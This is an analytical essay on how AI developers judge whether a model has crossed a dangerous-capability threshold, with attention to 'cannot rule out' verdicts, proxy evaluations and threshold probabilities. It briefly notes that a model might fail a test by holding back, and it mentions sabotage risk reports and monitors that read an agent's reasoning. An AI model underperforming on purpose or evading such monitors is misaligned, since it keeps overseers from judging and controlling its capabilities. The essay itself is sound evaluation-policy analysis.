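# Yes-or-No Verdicts and Probabilities in Judging Whether an AI Model Has a Dangerous Capability

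## Capability thresholds and how developers decide whether a model has crossed one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which an AI developer plans to strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make the ability less likely to lead to harm. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second program that screens its answers, ban accounts, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Before releasing a new model, the developer gathers evidence about what it can do, compares that evidence with the thresholds, and makes a determination, which is its official yes-or-no finding on whether the model has crossed one.

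The practice dates from 2023, when Holden Karnofsky developed the idea with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reasons that if a company has a policy that a model with ability X is unsafe to train without protections Y, it will probably work hard to have Y ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December.

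According to GovAI, an AI governance research institute, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy links thresholds to pausing more loosely. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It still lists protections for each threshold and undertakes to discuss, in regular risk reports, whether it believes it has crossed any of them.

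### Two current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, sets the High threshold for biology at whether a model can "provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the framework's fuller wording, which defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and requires the assistance to go beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is similar and gives an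 undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

For AI research, Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles its earlier pace and automated research is plausibly behind much of the speed-up. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is considerably lower. A model reaches it by being as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

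None of these is a test score. "Meaningful" has no unit, and no exam measures the replacement of a research staff. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give very specific advance detail about which evaluations will settle the matter, so its staff have to argue from whatever results they have to the wording of the threshold. (These are thresholds of ability; a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer will accept.)

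### Why nobody tests the dangerous task itself

The direct test of the biological threshold would be to give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon. Because a positive result would mean that someone had made a weapon, developers rely on proxy evaluations, which are safe tests that stand in for the dangerous task.

A proxy captures at best one part of what makes the real task hard. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Its tests for the High level therefore use questions about failed experiments. The Critical level concerns experts and novel threats, and one of its tests uses unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying the receptors of 35 mammals. The model has to predict the measurements it has not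 seen. The laboratory made the measurements with stand-in viruses that cannot replicate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the exercise is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it represents.

Tests of a model's ability to do AI research are limited mostly by scale. A company could be certain that a model can replace its researchers only by replacing them. So OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra smaller tasks. The model had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to fix, and speed up the training of a small language model on a single processor. Astra solved 78% of the bugs, below the score OpenAI associates with the High level. OpenAI cautions that success on the training task does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the scale of a leading model. About ten weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2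 Astra meets the High level for self-improvement and that its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not.

Tests of cybersecurity capabilities can be much more realistic, because experts can have a model attack real software inside a sealed laboratory. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI determined that the model had reached the Critical level, but Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. One route to the Critical level requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone has to decide how many systems are enough.

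### From test scores to a determination

OpenAI ran four proxy evaluations to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High level of biological capability. For each, it had chosen an indicative threshold, a score that it takes as a sign that the model may have the ability. In three of them, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the fourth, a test of tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

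| Proxy evaluation | Content | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
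| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the line and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It added that wet-lab uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, might change that conclusion.

The result of three out of four is less clear-cut than it sounds. Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals count as right answers; on the raw score it misses by almost 17 points. OpenAI also suspects that this test and TroubleshootingBench are at or near saturation, the point at which models score too well for a test to tell them apart, and it may retire both. Counting every refusal as a success overstates what the model knows, while better prompting or further training could draw out abilities that the tests missed. The tests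 also measure only answers to questions. It is only a reasonable guess that a model that troubleshoots better than most virologists would help a novice complete the real work.

Astra fell short of the Critical level on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI found the indicative threshold difficult to set for three of those tests and settled on provisional figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

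Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the adversary. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without biological safeguards. The scientists used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the experts reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the specific findings, saying that publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, so readers have the experts' opinion but not the material behind it.

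In the same document, OpenAI describes a simulated laboratory exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for this exercise, so the result can inform a judgement but cannot count as a pass or a fail.

Outside testers also contribute, usually with little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its final report reached OpenAI on November 13, and the model went on sale on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

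At Anthropic, subject experts then draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch. For a model at the High level in biology, those safeguards are mainly refusals, blocked answers and account bans. OpenAI reasons that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so an occasional failure in one layer of defence matters less than whether the safeguards consistently slow the attacker down.

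### What a one-word verdict combines

A "High" rating combines a belief about what a model can do, a standard of proof, and a choice of action, although it reads like a plain description of the model.

Two developers can agree about a model's capabilities and still give opposite verdicts on whether it has crossed a threshold, because they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose both think the model probably falls short of the threshold, but neither is sure. The first declares a crossing only on strong evidence that the model is above the threshold, so it answers no. The second clears a model only on strong evidence that it is below the threshold, so it answers yes.

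OpenAI's biological finding for GPT-6 Astra contains a small example of the blur. In the opening summary of its assessment, OpenAI determines that Astra "reaches" the High level. In the detailed discussion, it is treating Astra as High, as a precaution. The summary expresses a belief, and the detailed discussion describes what the company will do while it remains in some doubt. The label is the same in both places. (Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on a similar precautionary basis in 2025.)

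OpenAI responded to the same model's cyber abilities in stages. It first announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", meaning that its evidence could not prove the model lacked them. It tightened its internal controls while the question was still open. On September 1, after further tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

A developer can also act after deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold at the time for fully automating entry-level AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing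 its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it did not want to rely on the subjective assessments alone.

### A verdict, a number, or both

Probability here means degree of belief, or how confident a person is, given the evidence, that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives 0.7 to the claim that a model is at or above a threshold would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. A threshold probability is the probability, given the evidence, that a model's capability is at or above a stated threshold.

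Forecasters are calibrated if, across their whole record, about X% of the claims they give a probability of X% turn out to be true. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. An observer can learn very little about anyone's calibration from the outcome for one day or one model.

People who want developers to publish a threshold probability argue first that a verdict hides how certain the developer is. A developer may write "does not cross" when it is almost certain or when it has only narrowly reached that conclusion. Anthropic's remarks about Claude Opus 4.6 show that its doubt was growing, but not whether the chance of a crossing was nearer to 5% or 40%, and a regulator or customer should react quite differently to those two figures. Individual commentators' wording can be just as imprecise. In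 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the new models deserve the Critical label in biology, but adds, "I am not so confident that they don't". Another reader could agree with that sentence and have a very different probability in mind.

People who favor a yes-or-no verdict argue that the company must either release the model or hold it back, and that someone has to answer for that choice by a certain date. A yes triggers duties that staff have prepared for and that outsiders can check. Karnofsky hoped that embarrassment would drive companies to prepare, which depends on a standard that a company can visibly fail to meet. A published probability of 0.4 doesn't oblige anyone to act until someone has also decided what must be done at that probability.

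A developer could publish both a yes-or-no verdict and a probability. The dispute is then about whether anyone can produce a trustworthy probability, and whether publishing one would weaken the developer's commitments.

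## What "cannot rule out" means and what action follows from it

When the evidence is mixed, developers write that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and then usually apply the safeguards for that threshold. This verdict is neither a plain yes or no nor a probability. Some readers take it as a cautious yes, others as a no with a disclaimer. Its meaning is easier to see when compared with three other statements a developer might make about the same model.

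"We found that it crossed" states a belief that the model has the ability. "We could not rule out that it crossed" means that nobody has shown the model lacks the ability. "We treat it as having crossed" describes what the developer will do, and is the usual wording for a precautionary activation, in which the developer applies the safeguards for a threshold without having found that the model crossed it. "We ruled it out" states a rule-out, a finding that the evidence is strong enough to treat the model as below the threshold.

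| Wording | Who has to prove something | Threshold probabilities that fit the words | An example, and what the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| We found that it crossed | Whoever says that the model has the ability | Above 50%, and probably far above | GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, September 2026: OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced abilities |
| We could not rule out that it crossed | Whoever says that the model lacks the ability | Anything from a few percent to almost 100% | GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, August 2026: OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of stricter controls |
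| We treat it as having crossed | Nobody, because the sentence makes no claim about the model | Any | GPT-6 Astra in biology, September 2026: OpenAI relied on refusals, blocked answers and account bans |
| We ruled it out | Whoever says that the model lacks the ability | Low, but how low is unstated | Claude Opus 4.6 in AI research, February 2026: Anthropic took on no new duties but published a sabotage report anyway |

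No developer attached a figure to any of these verdicts. The ranges are only what the ordinary meaning of the words allows.

### The unstated probability

Testing can never rule out a capability in the literal sense. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model is above the capability threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then fails a test that any model below the threshold would fail, and that a model above it would fail only once in 50 tries. The evaluator multiplies the odds by 1/50 and gets 1 to 200, or about 0.5%. Failing a second, independent test of the same quality would bring the odds to 1 to 10,000. More failed tests would lower the probability further, but never to zero.

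Real proxy evaluations are much weaker than that. A capable model might fail because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back. If a model above the threshold would fail half the time, one failure lowers the evaluator's probability that the model is above the threshold only from 20% to about 11%.

Developers do still rule capabilities out, so they must regard some remaining probability as small enough to ignore. If *r* is the highest such probability, "we cannot rule it out" means that the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above *r*. If the developer has not announced a crossing either, the probability is between *r* and *c*, the lowest probability at which it would announce one.

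That gap can be very wide. A strict developer might rule out a crossing only below 1% and announce one only above 95%, while a more relaxed developer might use 10% and 60%. At a probability of 5%, the strict developer writes that it cannot rule out a crossing, while the relaxed one rules it out. At 70%, the strict developer still writes that it cannot rule out a crossing, while the relaxed one announces it. A reader who doesn't know *r* and *c* learns little from the wording.

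People at the company may never have written *r* down or even thought of it as a number. The value may also drift from one decision to the next, which is harder to detect and probably more worrying.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic made the best-known use of "cannot rule out" when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied the phrase to the CBRN-3 threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that crossed the threshold required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are stricter than the ASL-2 safeguards Anthropic had used until then.

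Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy evaluations, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", and Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards.

The policy at the time put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use the weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, the stronger safeguards applied to a model that reached a threshold, and also to one that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. This makes Anthropic's account of its decision slightly odd. It presented ASL-3 as a precaution that the policy allowed, while it continued to study whether the policy required it. Read literally, the policy already required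 ASL-3, because Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Perhaps the company thought that the requirement began only once it had finished evaluating the model.

For Opus 4, Anthropic ran classifiers, separate programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous answers. Its security plan involved more than 100 controls on access to the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, to make the weights, a very large file, harder to steal. The company accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate questions and use some extra computing power. It reserved the right to remove the new protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

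The same release shows that Anthropic's *r* was above zero. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the next package, ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds, though it had also improved. Neither judgement can have been certain. Anthropic thought the remaining chance of being wrong was low enough, but outsiders do not know how low it was.

### Treating a model as High, and early-warning alerts

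OpenAI took a similar position that summer in different words. According to Fortune (2025), the company's executives expected in June 2025 that upcoming models would reach the High classification for biological risk. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. The company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

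Readers learn less about a model from "We treat it as High" than from "we cannot rule it out". A developer might treat a model as High when it sees a 10% chance that the model has the capability, because the safeguards cost little, or a 90% chance, because it wants to avoid committing itself. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, OpenAI treated three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and least expensive. OpenAI probably did not think all three were equally likely to reach the High threshold. Its safeguards varied even though the verdict was the same, since it added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity to Sol and Terra but not to Luna.

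The company was more definite about the next level up, Critical. It stated that none of the three reached that level in cybersecurity, because Sol and Terra could find flaws and build pieces of an attack but could not complete one against a hardened target without help. This kind of failure is much stronger evidence for ruling out a capability than a low score on a written test, although better prompting might still have produced a success.

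Google DeepMind sets an alert level on its tests that a model should pass before it reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert level for its first cybersecurity threshold but had not reached the critical level itself. It thought that revisions over the following months might reach that level, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Because the alert level is defined by a test score, Google DeepMind could give a plain yes on whether the model had passed it and still leave open the harder question about the critical level. However, passing the alert level doesn't show how likely a model is to cross the critical one.

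### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

By contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for entry-level AI research, despite growing doubts that it had already voiced about Opus 4.5. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, keeping that earlier model at ASL-3 was "a non-trivial decision", and Anthropic expected in practice to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy.

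The tests no longer helped much. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on a forum, points out that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up in one experimental set-up, where the task's threshold was 100-fold. A test designed to show that a model lacks an ability cannot rule that ability out if the model passes. Passing doesn't show that the model has crossed the capability threshold either, because speeding up a piece of code is a small part of a researcher's job. The critique concludes that the verdict now rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

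Anthropic made this decision and the one about Opus 4 under the same version of its policy, but it treated doubt differently. Doubt about biology was enough to activate the safeguards in 2025, whereas in 2026 Anthropic reached a finding of "does not cross" despite its doubt about AI research. Anthropic could reply that it did make a determination this time, though on more subjective evidence than it would like. But when a developer's doubt grows and its verdict stays the same, either its probability that the model has the capability was far enough below *r* to rise without reaching it, or *r* has gone up, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

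Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release decision was correct, but that the process behind it was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. A developer can guess right about one model, but it needs a method that still works when a model is closer to the threshold for a dangerous capability.

Anthropic's remedy was a trigger that it could judge more easily. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is much easier than deciding whether one of them could replace a junior researcher, but it still leaves some room for interpretation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 at first extended the promise to all future models exceeding Opus 4.5, and on February 10 the company added the word "frontier" to match its original commitment.

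### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, explaining that it had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. In May 2025 Anthropic had described this doubt as a matter for further evaluation, but it proved lasting, and ASL-3 remained in force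 for the relevant models.

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it wrote, its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case". This is partly because the burden of proof differs. Anthropic treated a model as dangerous until someone showed that it was far enough below the threshold, so "we cannot rule it out" was reason enough to spend money on safeguards. A government deciding whether to restrict an entire industry generally wants evidence of danger first, so the same statement does little to persuade it.

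Anthropic might have made a stronger case for action with a number. If it had written that there was a 30% chance that its model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, a minister could have weighed that risk against the drawbacks of acting. A minister who reads "cannot rule out" might reasonably assume 2%. But a number might not have changed much. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, and officials who did not want to act could have disputed a 30% estimate as easily as they ignored "cannot rule out".

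### CB-1, CB-2 and safeguards for a threshold that the model did not cross

Anthropic's rewritten policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping novices make known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names, with stricter safeguards in Fable and more permissive ones, for vetted users, in Mythos. On September 1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2. The CB-1 part is a plain finding that the model crossed the threshold. That threshold is worded much like CBRN-3, on which Anthropic could not reach a decision in 2025, so the company did eventually reach a definite answer at that level, though for a much stronger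 model.

Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 was no, but it kept the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, after placing that model between CB-1 and CB-2 too. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote instead that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it applied the same safeguards. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. It is unclear what Anthropic meant by the change to "treat", if anything.

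What a "no" at CB-2 rules out also depends on the threshold's current definition. In May 2026 Anthropic revised it "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new text may well describe the danger better. But it also appears to describe a greater ability, which is easier to rule out. A model can therefore move from "cannot rule out" to "ruled out" because the definition changed, without any new test results.

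Outside testers do not take over the burden of proof. Anthropic wrote that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its determination about AI research. METR (2026), which had access to the model for ten business days, said that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, which is a related but different question from whether it meets the threshold.

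### OpenAI's determinations from August to November 2026

The cybersecurity verdict on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer starting with "cannot rule out" and then settling the question. On the evening of August 6, with a few days of test results, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists what the company did. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted the weights more strongly, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. It also paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

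OpenAI announced 25 days later that Astra met the threshold. It had suspected that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attack-building partly because the flaws had appeared in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that test and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a laboratory exercise, it started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control. OpenAI then gave only a small group of testers access to the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

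Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to trigger the tougher safeguards in the company's protocol. But OpenAI had already applied many of the internal safeguards in August, only because it could not rule out the capability. The September finding affected the terms of release more than it affected those internal safeguards.

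OpenAI resolved its doubt in less than a month because cybersecurity tests can be so realistic. In biology, more than 15 months passed between Anthropic's first "could not rule out" and its finding of CB-1 in Mythos 5.1. So the same words can describe a brief doubt while testers finish their work or one that may outlast the model.

OpenAI's wording on biology became more definite over the same months. In July OpenAI was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High. In September it used both that wording and a plain finding for GPT-6 Astra. In November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Yet scores on the tests for High in biology had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability.

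OpenAI may have become more confident as evidence accumulated across several models, or someone may have changed the verb only to shorten the sentence. A published threshold probability would have shown which. If it had risen from 60% in July to 90% in November, readers would have known that the new verb reflected greater confidence.

### Intermediate warning levels

Developers could improve on "cannot rule out" without publishing numbers by adding warning levels. Under a proposal prompted by Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5, they would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and set the warning levels between them. Each level would concern a bottleneck, meaning a step that currently stops most people, and would come with safeguards that the developer had promised in advance.

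The levels would have to use data a developer can collect. In an uplift trial, for example, a developer might say that a model reaches one level if novices using it finish a harmless stand-in procedure in half the time that novices without it need, and a higher level if they finish without corrections from an expert. The developer could set separate levels for knowledge and for practical execution.

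The argument for this is that the two verdicts require different amounts of evidence. To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, a developer needs evidence that it can help with nearly the whole process of making a novel weapon, but one missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it has not. Results from proxy evaluations can therefore always look suggestive but insufficient, and verdicts will lean towards "not crossed" even if everyone is honest. Anthropic reasoned this way about Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. With intermediate levels, evidence of partial progress would trigger safeguards by itself, and the developer would have to justify not applying them.

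Some of the asymmetry is legitimate. If a project has five necessary steps and the model gives a team an 80% chance at each, the team's chance of completing all five is only about 33%. A real gap at one step is strong evidence that the model cannot supply the whole process. The complaint is fair when a developer treats a step it has not tested as one the model cannot do.

More lines would also create more borderline cases. Questions such as how to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals would arise at every level. Uplift trials are slow, so a new model might arrive before the developer knew which level the old one had reached. But a mistake about one of several lines would do less damage than a mistake about the only line, because the safeguards would change in smaller steps.

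The proposal would help most by settling who decides and when. At present Anthropic applies extra safeguards below CB-2 at its own discretion and could withdraw them the same way. OpenAI is in a similar position in biology. It judged GPT-6 Astra to be below Critical but had begun preparing for a model to cross that threshold, drawing up four threat scenarios and holding a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. A warning level would make such preparations a commitment that outsiders could check. It would not include an estimate of how likely the model is to be above the red line already, so a developer could apply every intermediate safeguard on schedule and readers still would not know whether that probability was closer to 5% or 50%.

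### The case for the phrase

The best defence of "cannot rule out" is that it lets a developer act before it knows whether a model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic had safeguards on Opus 4 from the day of its release, and nine months later it still described its biological evidence as ambiguous. OpenAI paused work on Astra the day after its staff became worried. If either company had first needed a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, it would have acted later, and employees who wanted a quick release would have had a reason to prolong the argument.

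The phrase also lets colleagues agree on an action without agreeing on a probability. Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold, and another thinks the chance is 60%. Both will support the safeguards as long as 10% is above the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth taking. Making them agree on a figure first would take time without changing what the company does.

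But that works only while the burden of the precaution is small compared with the harm. Anthropic reports that it could put ASL-3 in place at a reasonable cost to the company, but warns that this may not hold at higher levels. It cites RAND, a research institute, which reported that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. If a precaution means halting a model for a year, the break-even probability might be 30%. The adviser at 10% would then want to release the model and the adviser at 60% would want to stop, although both could sign a statement that they cannot rule out a crossing.

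## What the probability would be a probability of

Two advisers who agree about everything a model can do may still give different probabilities that it is dangerous. One may say 10%, meaning the chance that it would double a novice's odds of making a weapon, and the other 60%, meaning the chance that it would help a novice at all. The statement "There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous" is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to at least four events, whose probabilities can differ by a factor of several hundred.

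### Four events that "dangerous" could mean

| Event | What would settle the question | What can change the probability while the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capability is at or above the threshold | Full knowledge of what the model can do, and a precise threshold | A rewritten threshold |
| The model would pass a specified trial | Running the trial | The number of attempts, the computing budget and the testers' skill |
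| Someone will misuse the model | Watching what users do over a stated period | Who has access, and how well the safeguards work |
| A catastrophe will follow | Watching for one and tracing its cause | Access and safeguards, but also policing, vaccines and luck |

A threshold probability concerns only a model's capability, whereas the probability of passing a trial can also depend heavily on the details of the trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Testers would fix in advance the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A model would pass if a statistical lower bound on its success rate exceeded zero, which happens as soon as it succeeds once. A model that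 completes the attack 5% of the time would therefore have about a 40% chance of passing with ten attempts but only a 5% chance with one.

Misuse, loosely defined, is close to certain. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A probability of misuse is informative only if the forecaster specifies what counts, such as a serious attempt within a year to make a mass-casualty weapon with the model's help. The probability also depends on the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Switching them on made misuse harder without making the models less capable.

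An invented example shows how much these probabilities can differ. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. A model above it would pass a certain trial 90% of the time and a model below it 10% of the time, so the chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. There is a 5% chance that someone uses the model in a serious attempt within a year. The attempt would succeed 2% of the time if the model is above the threshold and 0.5% of the time if it is below, which is also the success rate without any model. The chance of a catastrophe in which the attacker used the model is then 0.05 × (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.005), or 0.04%. Some of those attackers would have succeeded anyway, so the chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened without the model is lower, at 0.015%.

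A critic could quote the 26% and a press officer the 0.015%, and both would be telling the truth about the same model. (Weighting each outcome by its severity would give the expected harm, which is no longer a probability.)

### Vagueness and uncertainty

Evidence can reduce uncertainty about how much a model helps novices, but it can't remove the vagueness of a word like "significantly". If testers learned that the model multiplies novices' success rate by exactly 1.6, they could still disagree about whether it "significantly" helps them. No further experiment would settle the disagreement, because it is about what the word means.

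Safety policies contain many such words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that their thresholds often use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list the cybersecurity terms "meaningful uplift", from Microsoft, and "material uplift", from Amazon.

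In April 2026, the CB-2 threshold still had its old wording, under which a model had to "significantly help" threat actors, and the verdict depended on how one read that vague phrase. Anterola and colleagues recount that the company acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, many models already gave such actors "significant help". The company decided that the literal reading missed the risks the policy was about, and that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold. On the same evidence, the probability that the model crossed the threshold was close to 100% under the literal reading and presumably far lower under the intended one.

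Anthropic's rewrite the following month made CB-2 easier to reach in some respects, although the new version looks harder. The old version required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but comparable damage is now enough. The team using the model may also be richer, with millions of dollars to spend. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic maintained that its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

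That would follow if every model above the new threshold were also above the old one, since an event can't be more probable than one that contains it. But a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. For example, a model that could replace the experts needed for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 might cross only the new one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on a forum, questions whether Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations after such a change. Anthropic may still have been right about the verdict, because its case rested mainly on the weak scientific reasoning and strategic judgement of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and those weaknesses would matter under either wording.

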